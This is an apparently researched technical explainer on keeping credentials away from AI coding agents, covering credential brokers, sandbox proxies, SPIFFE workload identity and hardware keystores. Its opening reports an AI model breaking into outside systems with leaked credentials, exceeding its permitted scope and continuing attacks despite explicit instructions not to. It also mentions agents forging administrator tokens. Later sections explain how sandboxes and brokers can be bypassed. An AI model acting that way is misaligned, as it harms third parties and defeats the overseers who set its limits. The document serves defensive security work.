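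The totals that exist differ widely. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems and found four incidents. In one of them, Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by an outside system to get into a security company's database. The search covered all sorts of training and testing, though, and only 9.2 million transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes a much higher rate in the UK test, where Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. In that test, the model had its safeguards off and was working on a hard hacking task with internet access. Neither figure is strong evidence of how a coding agent fixing bugs at an ordinary company would behave, and neither counts stolen credentials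 specifically.

In experiments, researchers can at least set the number of attempts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the UK incident with simulated responses so that the models' actions couldn't affect a real person. Mythos 5 continued its attack in every observed sample, even after the researchers had made 16 edits to its working notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. It still attacked in three of 25 samples when the notes also included an explicit instruction not to. However, models sometimes notice that they are in a simulation and may behave differently because of it, so the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study.

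Such incidents are also probably undercounted. Anthropic's first search of its own models' transcripts, roughly 141,000 of them, missed one of its four incidents. A company affected by such an incident has less evidence to work with. When an agent acts under a developer's token, the company has no reason to suspect an agent was involved unless something else looks wrong.

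## How can an agent use a credential it cannot read?

The code host needs a valid credential to accept a push from agent A, but a credential broker outside the sandbox can add it after A's request leaves the sandbox. A can then push code without ever having a copy of the credential to leak or pass on.

### One push through a broker

Before A starts work, the company gives the code host's token to the broker. It puts a placeholder, a made-up string that no service accepts, where A's tools expect to find the token. It also configures the sandbox to send outgoing requests to the broker.

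When A pushes a change, its Git program (the standard tool for tracking and uploading code) reads the placeholder and puts it in an ordinary request. The broker identifies the session, meaning the run of the agent that sent the request. It then checks the destination and looks for a rule that allows A to push to billing. If there is one, the broker decrypts the real token, replaces the placeholder with it and forwards the request. It records the session, the destination and the outcome. The code host receives a normal push from the company's account, and its response returns to A through the broker. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* describes nearly the same steps, apart from the record, for Agent Vault, an open-source broker that Infisical maintains.

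The placeholder lets existing tools run unchanged. GitHub's command-line program, for example, checks that it has a token before it contacts GitHub. Schmid (2026), in *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, satisfies this check in a sandbox for Google's Gemini models by setting the token to the word "dummy", which a proxy outside replaces with the real one. (A proxy is a service that passes on requests for other programs, and most brokers are proxies.)

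This works only if the program sends the secret unchanged. Some services, including AWS, expect the program to compute a signature from the secret. A program in the sandbox would compute it from the placeholder, so the service would reject the signature. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* notes this limitation. For these services, something outside the sandbox must also compute the signature.

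The broker also has to decrypt A's requests to find the placeholder. The requests normally travel over HTTPS, which encrypts everything between the program and the server, including the header, the part of a request that usually carries the token. Programs check a server's certificate to confirm that they have reached the right server, so the company sets up the sandbox to trust certificates that the broker issues. A's programs then make their encrypted connection to the broker as if it were the code host. The broker decrypts the request, changes it, and sends it to the real code host over a second encrypted connection.

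As a result, the broker can read everything A sends and receives this way, including private code and any credential left in the sandbox. If another company runs the broker, that company can read it too. Pluto Security (2026), an outside firm that examined Anthropic's Managed Agents from inside a sandbox, found that Anthropic's proxy decrypts all outgoing traffic. But a guard needs this access too, because without it the guard could see only that A was contacting the code host, not which repository A was pushing to.

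### Older programs that hold keys

Keeping keys in a separate program is a much older practice than using AI agents. SSH, a standard way to log in to another machine, lets users prove who they are with a private key. Ylonen's *ssh-agent* (1999), a manual page that dates back to 1995, describes a program that holds these keys for the length of a login session. A program that needs to log in sends ssh-agent data to sign and gets back the signature. The private key never leaves ssh-agent, according to OpenBSD's *ssh-agent* (2002), a later version of the manual.

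This protects a key better than a broker can protect a bearer token, because a signature made for one login can't be reused for another, while the broker has to send the reusable token itself to the service each time.

OpenBSD also notes that the administrator, or another program belonging to the same user, can easily abuse the connection to ssh-agent. A coding agent running under a developer's account is such a program, so it can request signatures made with the developer's key even though it can't copy the key.

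Plan 9, an experimental operating system from Bell Labs, took the idea further with factotum, a program that holds all of a user's keys and carries out the login exchange with each service (Cox, Grosse and colleagues, 2002, *Security in Plan 9*). Other programs no longer needed the keys or login code. According to Cox and colleagues, services could therefore run with fewer privileges, and even old, unmodified programs could benefit from a single login.

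A broker for AI agents does much the same for web requests. The main difference is that the broker acts for the agent's overseers, so it also needs rules about what the agent may do. Factotum acts for the user whose keys it holds and has little reason to refuse that user's programs.

### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Anthropic's hosted service, launched in April 2026, at first ran everything in a single container. Security was only one reason to change this. The shared container made editing files simple, but if it failed, the session was lost. Engineers also struggled to investigate stuck sessions because the container often held user data. Anthropic now runs the harness outside the sandbox, and the harness calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a command and getting text back. If the sandbox fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to Claude, which can ask for a new sandbox.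 If the harness fails, a new one reads the session log and continues from the last event.

This security measure also cut the median wait for Claude's first output by about 60%, because Claude can begin responding before a container has started. But a broker adds a little delay to every request, and an agent may make hundreds of calls in a row, so Infisical recommends running the broker close to the agent.

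For tools that use MCP, Anthropic keeps the credentials in a vault. Claude calls the tool through a proxy and presents a token tied to the session. The proxy then fetches the credential from the vault and contacts the service. The harness has no access to the credential either. For Git, Anthropic uses the repository's access token to clone the repository into the sandbox at the start, and connects the token to the sandbox's Git settings so that the agent can push and pull without handling it.

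This description of the Git method does not make clear where the token is. Git normally keeps its settings in an ordinary file inside the repository, and the agent could read the token if it were stored there. Anthropic's current documentation, *Accessing GitHub*, states that the service does not repeat the token in its responses to customers, but does not state where the token is during a session. *Managed Agents*, a copy of Anthropic's developer guide on a third-party site, states that the token never enters the container and that a Git proxy adds it to each request outside the container. Anthropic gives the same assurance about GitHub credentials in a related product, Claude Code on the web. The token is therefore probably out of the agent's reach, but a company that depends on this should search the sandbox for the token.

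At first, the service had no safe way to give keys to other command-line programs. The *Managed Agents* guide told developers to use an MCP tool or make the call from their own software, and warned them not to put keys in prompts, where they would stay in the session's history. Anthropic later added a vault for environment variables, introduced in *New in Claude Managed Agents*. The variable in the sandbox contains only a placeholder, so a program that inherits or prints it doesn't expose the key. If the key in the vault is replaced, running sessions use the new one without a restart.

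How well this protects a key depends on the sandbox's network policy and on whether the customer lists the hosts for which the proxy may insert the key. Anthropic strongly recommends setting such a list. Without one, Anthropic explains, only the network policy limits where the key can go. If that policy is also unrestricted, nothing in the configuration stops the real key from reaching a stranger's server.

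The other setting controls whether the proxy replaces placeholders in a request's header, its body (the content being sent), or both, which is the default. Agents often assemble the body from whatever they are working on, so if A copied its environment variables into a bug report, the proxy could replace a placeholder with a real key in the published text. Most services read the key from the header, so replacing placeholders only there is usually enough.

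### Docker's sandboxes

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar design for agents that run on a developer's own machine. A proxy on the machine but outside the sandbox adds credentials to requests, and programs in the sandbox see only a stand-in such as "proxy-managed". The real keys are normally stored in the operating system's keychain. The proxy also adds the model provider's key, so the agent software can use its model without holding that key, which deals with the problem Vyskočil and colleagues raised. The proxy adds credentials only to encrypted requests, because anyone along the route could read them in an unencrypted one.

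Developers can extend a sandbox with add-ons called kits. When a kit from outside Docker requests a credential, the developer has to approve both the credential and the domains that may receive it. If nobody is available to approve them, the sandbox starts without the credential. For secrets that developers set up by hand, the proxy replaces placeholders only in the headers they choose.

A company would need to know about some exceptions. A kit can request that the real token from a login enter the sandbox. Developers can also have the proxy fetch a secret by running a program on the host machine. Docker tells them to keep that program out of any folder the sandbox can write to, because an agent could otherwise change code that runs outside its sandbox.

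A stored secret is available to every sandbox unless the developer limits it to one sandbox, so if A and B ran on the same machine, their pushes would be indistinguishable to the code host.

Docker also forwards the developer's ssh-agent into the sandbox by default, although newer kits have to request it. Programs inside can then obtain signatures without being able to read the key, and Docker suggests using this to sign code changes. A change that the agent wrote on its own could then carry the developer's valid signature, which would mislead anyone who takes it as proof that the developer made the change. A separate signing key for the agent, also held outside the sandbox, would avoid this.

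### Going around the broker

If A ignores the broker and contacts the code host directly, its request carries a placeholder or no credential, and the code host rejects it. The guard therefore doesn't have to cover every route A might take, as Gemini CLI's file check would have had to. Keeping the credential outside the sandbox thus also enforces the guard, which meets Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor, at least for actions that need this credential.

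An agent can do many things without the credential. The agent in the UK test, for example, opened its own GitHub accounts. The broker should therefore be the only way out of the sandbox. Pluto Security tried to get around Anthropic's proxy and failed. The sandbox could not look up internet addresses by itself, a firewall blocked direct connections, and the cloud's local service for machine credentials did not respond.

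A proxy that handles all traffic can still let nearly all of it through. Pluto Security found that an agent set up according to Anthropic's quickstart guide had unrestricted internet access and could use all eight built-in tools without human approval. When the researchers switched to limited access and allowed a single host, the proxy's list of allowed hosts also included six that Anthropic uses, one of them for an error-reporting service.

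Anthropic's current documentation, *Cloud environment setup*, recommends limited network access unless the agent needs sites that nobody can list in advance. It doesn't say which mode applies if the customer chooses neither, though Anthropic's Japanese version of the page gives unrestricted access as the default. Even with limited access, the option that lets an agent install packages also opens GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, where an agent with its own account could upload data.

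A broker also fails if the agent can read another copy of the secret. Anthropic's vault protects only the secrets stored in it, and Pluto Security confirmed that agents can read ordinary environment variables, attached files and the system prompt. Old copies of a key are often scattered around a machine, so a company that adopts a broker should issue a new key and give it only to the broker.

A service can also return the secret in its response, for example in an error message that repeats the header it received. Docker searches each response for secrets that developers set up by hand, including several encoded forms, and masks any it finds. Docker acknowledges that this can't catch every form in which a service might return a secret.

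Anthropic replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests and does not change the responses. When a service exchanges a long-lived secret for a temporary token, the temporary token therefore arrives in the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises making the exchange outside the sandbox and storing the resulting token in the vault.

The broker has to know which agent is asking, so one agent must not be able to use another's session token. Pluto Security found the token for Anthropic's proxy in the sandbox's environment variables, where any program could read it. The token was valid for four hours and listed the organisation, the session and the permitted hosts. It was signed, so an agent could not alter it.

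The researchers then tried the token from another container, and the proxy refused it. They suspect that the proxy checks the token against the requesting container's network address. If so, a request must carry A's token and come from A's container to be accepted as A's. An agent can't pass on its network location by copying it into a file. Workload identity relies on the same kind of evidence, since a system issues it to a running program based on what the program is and where it runs.

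### A test of one vault

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) checked whether code in a sandbox could find the credentials that a broker was using on its behalf. They work for Corvic AI and tested the company's product, Corvic Security Vault, using their own account. They ran two tests in September 2026, one with a stored credential for GitHub and the other with a stored credential for FRED, an economic data service. They wrote down the expected result of every check in advance.

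In the GitHub test, the code queried GitHub for the logged-in user and received a valid identity, although it had sent no credential. This control was important because a sandbox with no working connection would also leak nothing.

The researchers also looked for the credentials and found none in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or in 12 places where programs usually store them. They sent requests to three echo services, which return whatever they receive, and no credential came back. In both tests, a request to OpenAI's service failed for lack of a credential, so the broker had not attached one meant for another company. Requests to two cloud providers' local credential services got no answer.

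All 16 scored checks had the expected result. Kenney and colleagues sort them into seven kinds of protection and do not give a separate total for each test. Five checks tested whether the broker limited a credential to the right host, one tested whether a permitted request worked, and each of the other five kinds had two checks.

The FRED credential, however, did not work, because the vault put it in the header and FRED expects it in the web address. Nothing leaked, and the researchers scored the failure separately as a configuration fault. The evidence that a broker can both hide a credential and use it successfully therefore comes only from GitHub.

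The result is believable, since a secret that never enters a sandbox can't be found there. But the checks followed a fixed script, and no model or human attacker was trying to defeat the vault. Kenney and colleagues didn't test what happens when a service redirects a request elsewhere or is compromised, and they didn't verify that the audit log was complete. The experiment is good evidence that the product worked as designed on that day, but it provides little evidence of how well the product would withstand agents like those in the OpenAI incident, which spent weeks looking for weaknesses.

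### The broker as a target

A broker holds many credentials in one place, so anyone who breaks into it may get them all. Kenney and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for their hosted applications. The OpenAI incident is a closer parallel because, like the package service in that incident, a broker has to be reachable from every sandbox it serves and process whatever the agents send.

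Putting copies of the keys in every sandbox is hardly safer, though, because an attacker needs to compromise only the weakest one. A broker lets a company concentrate its defences and monitoring in one place. A successful break-in to the broker does more damage, but the company can limit this by running separate brokers for different teams, so that the one serving A and B holds no keys for payroll.

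Infisical recommends running the broker on a different machine from the agents, because containers on the same machine share an operating system kernel, and a flaw in the kernel could expose the broker. It also advises against making the broker reachable from the public internet, because strangers could then send authenticated requests through it.

Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) adds that the company's vault encrypts each credential before storing it and releases it only for a signed request. Encryption protects the credentials if someone steals the stored data, but it offers less protection if someone takes control of the proxy, because the proxy must be able to obtain the decrypted credentials.

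Anderson's requirement that a guard be small enough to test completely is harder to meet. A broker that only replaced one string with another could be quite short. Docker's proxy also opens encrypted connections, handles logins, obtains secrets from other programs and searches responses for leaks. There are good reasons for these features, and some close gaps described above, but each adds code to the component agents have most reason to attack.

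### Misusing permitted requests

A broker prevents theft but not misuse, and how much misuse is possible depends on how closely it checks each request. The host lists in Anthropic's and Docker's products control where a credential may go. They can't separate A from B, because the billing and website repositories are on the same code host. If the credential covers both repositories, a rule that allows the host lets A push to either. The company needs a broker that also checks the repository, or a credential that works only for billing. Anthropic considers narrow permissions an obvious measure but does not rely on them alone.

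Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding a vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from one to five. The score fell from 25 to 4 for secrets pasted into a prompt, from 25 to 12 for prompt injection, and only from 20 to 15 for credentials with too many permissions. These scores are judgments rather than measurements, but the pattern is reasonable because a vault doesn't change what the service lets a credential do. The researchers recommend using fixed rules outside the model to check the host, the type of request, the exact resource and the user's rights. They would also require human approval for actions such as deleting or publishing data.

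Pluto Security found that Anthropic's service by default requires human approval for outside tools connected through MCP, but not for built-in tools, including the command line. A push that A makes from the command line would therefore go through without approval unless the company changed the setting. Pluto Security recommends requiring approval for commands and file changes. It accepts that this isn't practical for agents that work entirely alone, and suggests tighter network limits and closer monitoring for them.

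Even a broker that checks the repository can't tell whether a change to the billing code is harmful. It can read the change, but only a reviewer who understands the code could judge it. If the broker identifies sessions reliably and A cannot alter its records, the company can at least trace a bad push to A's session rather than blame B.

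## How can a program prove who it is without a stored secret?

A vault or a broker gives credentials only to programs it recognises, so each program needs a way to identify itself. Suppose the company moves all its keys into a vault, and agent A's harness logs in to the vault with a password. The harness has to read that password from somewhere, and anyone else who can read it can get everything the vault would give the harness. Encrypting the password doesn't help, because the harness would then need a decryption key. *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) calls this first secret "credential zero", among other names.

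A program doesn't need to present a secret if a trusted service can identify it from evidence that doesn't come from the program. The operating system records which account each program runs under, and a cloud provider records which machines it has rented to each customer. The service can get these facts directly from the operating system and the cloud provider, a process engineers call attestation, and then issue the program a workload identity.

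SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for workload identity. It defines the names programs are given, their identity documents and the way they request those documents. SPIRE is its open-source reference implementation.

### How SPIRE identifies a program

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a central server, which holds the signing keys and a list of rules, and a local service that runs on every machine. (SPIRE's documentation calls the local service an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.)

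An administrator first writes a rule that links an identity to a set of conditions. Vega gives the example of a payments service in Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. To get the service's identity, a program must run on an Amazon machine in a particular security group. It must also run in the "payments" area of Kubernetes, under a particular Kubernetes account, in a container started from a particular image (a package of files).

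When a machine starts, its local service has to prove to the server which machine it is on. On AWS, the local service gets the machine's identity document from Amazon and sends it to the server, which checks it with Amazon. The server then gives the local service its own identity and sends it only the rules that apply to that machine, so someone who took over one machine should be unable to get identities meant for other machines.

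The local service next creates a private key for each identity in its rules and asks the server to sign a matching identity document. The private keys never travel over the network.

When A's harness starts, it connects to the local service and requests its identity. It needs neither a password nor its own name to do this. The service queries the kernel to identify the process on the other end of the connection, then looks up details such as the process's user account and container. If these match a rule, the service returns the identity document and the private key.

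The harness had no secret before it made its request, but the machine may have needed one. If no cloud provider can vouch for a machine, an administrator can give its local service a join token, a temporary password from the server. The token is still an initial secret, although it works only once and expires after ten minutes by default. On machines with a security chip, a key held in the chip can replace the token.

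The arrangement depends on the server and its rules. Vega warns that someone who broke into the server's database could register their own programs, or add their own keys to the ones that other programs trust. A thief with the server's signing key could forge identities, much as the agents in the OpenAI incident forged administrator tokens. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists a default lifetime of 24 hours for the signing key, so a stolen copy should become useless fairly soon. The server can also keep an audit log, but doesn't by default.

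### Certificates and tokens

SPIFFE's *Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone* compares an identity document to a passport, which must be hard to forge and must clearly belong to the person presenting it. All of SPIFFE's documents are signed, which makes them hard to forge, but they differ in how well they show that the sender is the rightful holder.

A certificate contains the program's name and public key. When the harness connects to the guard, each side sends its certificate and proves it has the matching private key, a procedure called mutual TLS. Someone who has copied only the certificate can't pass this check. SPIRE's certificates last one hour by default. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*, the local service normally replaces a certificate halfway through its life, or about every 30 minutes.

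SPIFFE's ordinary token is a bearer token that names its intended recipient and, in SPIRE, lasts five minutes by default. Vega advises using certificates whenever possible, but they don't work on networks where a proxy between two programs ends the sender's encrypted connection and opens another to the recipient, because the sender's certificate never reaches the recipient.

Teleport's *What SPIFFE Answers for Workload Identity and What It Doesn’t* points out that if a SPIFFE token names two recipients, either one can use it to impersonate the sender to the other. Teleport sells an identity product built on SPIFFE, so it has an interest in such gaps, but SPIFFE itself acknowledges this one.

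SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID* describes a newer identity document that largely closes this gap. The document is a token containing the program's public key, and the recipient must reject it unless the sender also proves that it has the private key. The proof can cover a single request, whereas a certificate covers a whole connection. SPIFFE still classes the format as "incubating", and SPIRE's support for it is experimental and off by default.

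A copied private key works until its certificate expires. Even then, an intruder who is still on the machine may be able to get a new certificate from the local service, as with the temporary credentials that cloud platforms supply.

### Getting other services to accept the identity

An identity from the company's own SPIRE server works only with services that accept it, which can include the vault. According to HashiCorp's *SPIFFE*, version 1.21 of its Vault Enterprise product added logins with a SPIFFE identity. With such a login, A's harness would no longer need a password for the vault.

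Services run by other companies can accept the identity through identity federation, in which one organisation relies on identity documents that another issues. Anthropic's *Use WIF with SPIFFE* explains how a company can use this to give its programs access to Claude without storing a long-lived key. The company registers its SPIRE server's public keys with Anthropic and writes a rule that links an identity to an account. The program then sends Anthropic a SPIFFE token, and Anthropic checks its signature, intended recipient and lifetime. Anthropic returns a temporary access token, which lasts ten minutes in its example.

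Avirneni (2025), in *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD*, describes a similar exchange for automated build jobs that need access to AWS. Build services such as GitHub's already issue tokens that cloud providers accept, but Avirneni objects that each service puts different information in its tokens, and that rules based on the name of a repository or branch stop working when a team reorganises its code. A SPIFFE name can stay the same wherever the job runs. But somebody still has to write the rules for each cloud provider, and Avirneni's example for AWS links one exact SPIFFE name to one role.

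Many services don't accept outside identities, or accept them only in their own way. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) calls this the "last mile" problem and gives GitHub, Slack and Amazon's storage service as examples. For A and B, a broker would probably still have to hold the code host's token. But the broker could identify the requesting agent through SPIFFE, which would be stronger evidence than a session token that any program in the sandbox can read.

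### When the agent's code gets the same identity

SPIRE identifies a process by its surroundings, and an agent's code often has the same surroundings as the harness that started it. This could expose an identity in the setup described in Anthropic's federation instructions, where a helper program fetches the SPIFFE token and writes it to an in-memory folder shared with the application's container. The token never reaches the disk, and programs in that container can read it, as is normal for an ordinary application. But if the application is a harness that runs the model's commands in its own container, those commands may be able to read the token too.

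Using a certificate doesn't solve this. Under the SPIFFE specification, the local service doesn't require callers to authenticate, and it returns the private key unencrypted. If the harness and A's commands run under the same account in the same container, they will usually meet the same conditions. A script in a package that A installed could then request and receive A's identity. SPIRE would be working as designed, because the script would match the rule that identifies A's harness by where it runs. This design is reasonable for a web service, where the company chose every program in the container, but an agent keeps writing and downloading new programs.

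More detailed rules help only partly. SPIRE can check which program file a process came from, if the administrator turns this check on. But many harnesses are scripts that run in a general-purpose interpreter, and the agent's own scripts may use the same interpreter.

A precise name is also no use if other programs can meet the conditions for getting it. Microsoft's *Google Cloud Federation*, which documents a research project, shows a registration command that gives an individual agent its own SPIFFE name. A process qualifies for that name if it runs as root, the machine's administrator account, so every other program running as root on that machine would qualify too.

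Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes a cloud service in which an agent's tokens work only from their intended environment, such as a particular container. If A passed such a token to a program on another machine, it wouldn't work there, so these tokens are close to the non-transferable credentials that Bengio and colleagues ask for. But the restriction applies to the container as a whole, so by itself it wouldn't stop A's code from using a token that belonged to a harness in the same container.

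The company can fix this by giving A's identity to the harness or a separate proxy, and running A's code somewhere that doesn't qualify for it. For example, it could put a proxy in one container and A's sandbox in another. The rule would give A's identity only to the proxy's container, and the sandbox would have no connection to the local service. When A pushed a change, the proxy would receive the request and use A's private key to connect to the guard. The guard could then verify that the request came through A's proxy, and A's code would never have the key.

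The company could also give the sandbox its own identity, with few permissions. The guard could then distinguish requests made by A's code from those made by the harness.

Software companies have long used proxies to handle identity for other programs, but these proxies are not always separate enough for an agent. According to SPIFFE, each program traditionally had its own proxy next to it, called a sidecar, inside the same security boundary. In newer designs, a single proxy outside that boundary, which SPIFFE calls a broker, serves all the programs on a machine.

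SPIRE's usual procedure would give the broker its own identity instead of A's. SPIFFE has therefore drafted an interface through which an approved broker can request the identities of the programs it represents. Because this gives the broker considerable power, SPIFFE requires it to authenticate with a certificate and recommends keeping the interface out of reach of ordinary programs. The interface is at the incubating stage, and SPIRE's support for it is experimental.

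*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying existing workload identity and authorization standards to AI agents. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has adopted the draft. Its contributors work for AWS, OpenAI and several security companies, including the identity companies Ping Identity and Defakto Security.

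In the comment *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*, Bu (2026) supports separating the component that uses credentials from the one that plans the agent's actions. A planted instruction might mislead the planner, but the other component would still enforce its own, narrower rules. As with any broker, the benefit depends on how strict those rules are.

### How many agents should share an identity?

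If the company runs four copies of A, it must decide whether to give them all the same name. *Agent Identity and Access Management*, an article from Solo.io, argues against this. Solo.io sells networking software for Kubernetes, including products based on Istio, which manages connections between programs. Istio normally takes a program's SPIFFE identity from its Kubernetes account. Copies of a program usually share an account, so they also share an identity.

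Solo.io considers a shared identity fine for ordinary services but not for agents, because two copies of an agent may behave differently. In its example, one of four identical trading agents starts buying cryptocurrency at 3 a.m., which its permissions allow, while the other three do something else. An auditor would want to know which copy made the purchases, but could tell from the shared identity only that it was one of the four. Solo.io therefore proposes adding each copy's own number to the end of its SPIFFE name.

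The argument from behaviour is weaker than the argument from attribution, since copies of an ordinary program can also behave differently when they receive different inputs. OpenAI had the attribution problem when its agents shared a credential. A company could instead have each copy write its own session number in the log, but an agent that controlled this number could falsify it. If SPIRE assigned the name and a proxy outside the sandbox held the key, the agent couldn't change the name.

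Solo.io acknowledges that more names make permissions harder to manage, because nobody can write a separate rule for every copy that might exist. One solution is to write each rule for a group of names and record each copy's full name in the log. Anthropic's federation rules, for example, can match every SPIFFE name that starts with a given prefix, although Anthropic advises matching an exact name where possible. The four copies of A could then have the same permissions but appear separately in the log.

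Telling the copies apart is harder. If two copies run under the same account from the same image, SPIRE may be unable to distinguish them, even if the administrator has created several names. It needs further evidence, such as a distinct label on each container. The newer key-bound token has a related problem, because SPIFFE allows an issuer to give the same token to several copies of a program on one machine for speed and reliability. SPIFFE warns implementers to consider how this affects auditing.

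Google Cloud gives each deployed agent its own SPIFFE identity and a certificate valid for 24 hours, according to its *Agent Identity overview*. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity* contrasts this with the service accounts that ordinary programs use, which several programs often share. If a developer deletes an agent and deploys an identical one, the new agent gets a new identity. It doesn't inherit the old agent's permissions, so the developer has to grant them again. But a deployed agent may carry out many tasks for many people, and its identity doesn't show which task or person a given action was for.

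Teleport thinks this is the more important gap. In its article, the company asks how an agent could prove that it is acting for a particular person, with limited permissions, for thirty minutes. A SPIFFE identity contains nothing about the person or the task. Teleport also complains that the standard leaves its users to determine what a program may do once it has an identity and who decides which programs get one.

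Most of these limits were deliberate. Vega's 2020 assessment stated that authorization was outside SPIFFE's scope, and keeping it out has probably made the standard easier to combine with other systems. The complaint about who decides is more serious, because everything SPIRE proves depends on the registration rules. Teleport's product ties those decisions to the system that controls employees' access, so a company has one set of rules and one log to maintain. A company could get much of the same benefit without Teleport by controlling and reviewing changes to its SPIRE rules as carefully as it does changes to employees' permissions.

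IDPro's *Assembly Required*, which presents the thinking behind the IETF draft, is more optimistic about existing standards. It argues that the parts needed for agent identity already exist and that the problem is "an assembly gap". Teleport would probably agree that companies have to combine several parts, but it doubts that most will find this easy. Based on its own experience as a vendor rather than a survey, it reports that many companies test SPIRE successfully on a few services and then abandon wider use because of the work involved.

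Red Hat's design is an attempt at such an assembly. It uses certificates to show which service is calling and a separate token to show whom the call is for. Suppose an employee, Alice, asks an agent called summarizer-tech to summarise a document. Alice logs in and receives a token. A proxy in front of the service that runs the agent exchanges this token for a new one that names both Alice and summarizer-tech. The agent's service then identifies itself to the document service with its SPIFFE certificate and sends the new token.

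The document service verifies the certificate and the token separately and asks a policy service whether to allow the request. The agent gets the document only if both Alice and summarizer-tech have permission to read it. Red Hat doesn't give Alice a SPIFFE certificate because SPIRE's rules suit long-running services, whereas people log in and out all day.

Red Hat correctly notes that a compromised service can't forge the token, and that a thief with only the token can't get past the certificate check. But a compromised service would have its own private key and the tokens that users had sent it, so it could misuse a user's permissions until that user's token expired.

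The design also only partly settles the dispute over granularity. In the basic version, all the agents behind one service use that service's certificate, so only the token distinguishes summarizer-tech from another agent. In some deployments, Red Hat's software can give agents their own SPIFFE identities. The published version is a demonstration rather than a supported product, though it runs on OpenShift, which Red Hat sells.

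The two approaches would work well together for the company with A and B. Each copy of A could have its own SPIFFE name, which would appear in the guard's log, and a token could identify the employee who assigned the task. The company should keep both the private key and the token outside the sandbox, as with other credentials.

### What the identity proves

When the proxy presents a valid certificate for A, the guard can conclude that the sender has a private key that SPIRE recently issued to a program meeting the conditions for A's proxy. This is good evidence of which software is running and where, if the machine's kernel reported the facts correctly. Someone who controlled the kernel could falsify them, which is one reason to also want evidence from secure hardware.

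An agent's SPIFFE identity is a name. What the agent can do depends on the rules of the services that accept that name, and SPIRE doesn't measure how far anyone should trust the agent. So when HashiCorp writes that the identity can prove an agent's "origin, capabilities, and trust level", only the claim about origin is reasonable.

The conditions also describe the program that SPIRE examined, which is usually not the model, because most harnesses call a model that runs on another company's machines. The company could often switch A to a different model or rewrite its instructions without changing anything that SPIRE checks. A would keep the same identity even though it might behave very differently.

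The guard also can't tell from a certificate why A made a request. The proxy presents the same certificate whether A is making a genuine fix or a harmful change prompted by a planted instruction.

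## What does secure hardware add?

Someone who controls a machine's kernel can falsify the facts that SPIRE relies on or copy a program's private key from ordinary memory. Secure hardware can counter the falsification through hardware attestation, in which a processor signs evidence of which software the machine has loaded. It can prevent the copying by keeping the private key in a security chip, where no software can read it.

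A company can use a chip that holds a key without using attestation, and vice versa. The chip will normally sign for any program that has access to it, even if no one has checked that program. Attestation identifies the software, but the software may then receive a secret it can read.

### A key that stays in the chip

Several kinds of device hold keys this way. A hardware security module (HSM) is a dedicated device, usually in a data centre, that serves many programs. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security chip found in most modern PCs. Apple builds a similar component, the Secure Enclave, into its phones and laptops.

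Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, explain how a program uses such a device through PKCS#11, the usual programming interface. The device creates a key pair, keeps the private key, and gives the program a handle, which is a reference number valid only in the current session. To get a signature, the program sends the handle and the data, and the device returns only the signature.

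A secure chip works much like ssh-agent, except that ssh-agent keeps the key in its own memory, where an administrator can read it. A copy of the machine's entire memory would not contain a key that had always been in the chip. A company can also move an existing key into the chip, but older copies may survive elsewhere, so the protection is strongest for keys created in the chip.

A thief who can't copy a key can use it only while they have access to the machine. If the package service's signing key in the OpenAI incident had been in a hardware security module (HSM), the agents could not have left a copy for later runs. But while they controlled the service, they could probably still have obtained signatures from the HSM, and a token signed during the break-in would have worked until it expired or the company replaced the key.

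The company could use this hardware protection for the private key that identifies A's proxy and for the log-signing key. It doesn't suit bearer tokens, which the broker has to send whole.

Security chips also have bugs. TechSpot's *AMD's TPM implementation includes two high-severity flaws* (2026) reports that AMD had to fix its TPM code with firmware updates, so a company has to keep the firmware on these devices up to date, like any other software.

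### The confused deputy

If A can send requests to the chip, it can misuse the key without having a copy. A stranger can get a harmful change signed just by persuading A to request the signature, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files in the compiler's own directory, which also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the operating system allowed the compiler to overwrite the billing information because it had permission to write there.

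Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. From then on, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which one it meant to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a way to choose between them, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. A customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so one without a capability for the billing file couldn't direct output there.

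A keystore is in much the same position as the compiler. The company has authorized it to sign, and the agent chooses what to submit. The handle resembles a capability for the key, but it doesn't limit which documents the agent may submit. Like the guard, the keystore can't determine why A made a request.

### Five layers around a keystore

Sambrook and Sovio, who work at a Huawei hardware security laboratory in Helsinki, built a prototype that checks each request before it reaches the device. Only agents registered with the keystore can contact it. For each conversation, the prototype opens a short-lived session that limits the number of signatures and records the user's request word for word before the agent reads anything from outside. Fixed rules then determine whether the session allows the proposed action on the particular document, and a second language model compares the action with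 the user's request. The device is the fifth layer and signs only what has passed the other four.

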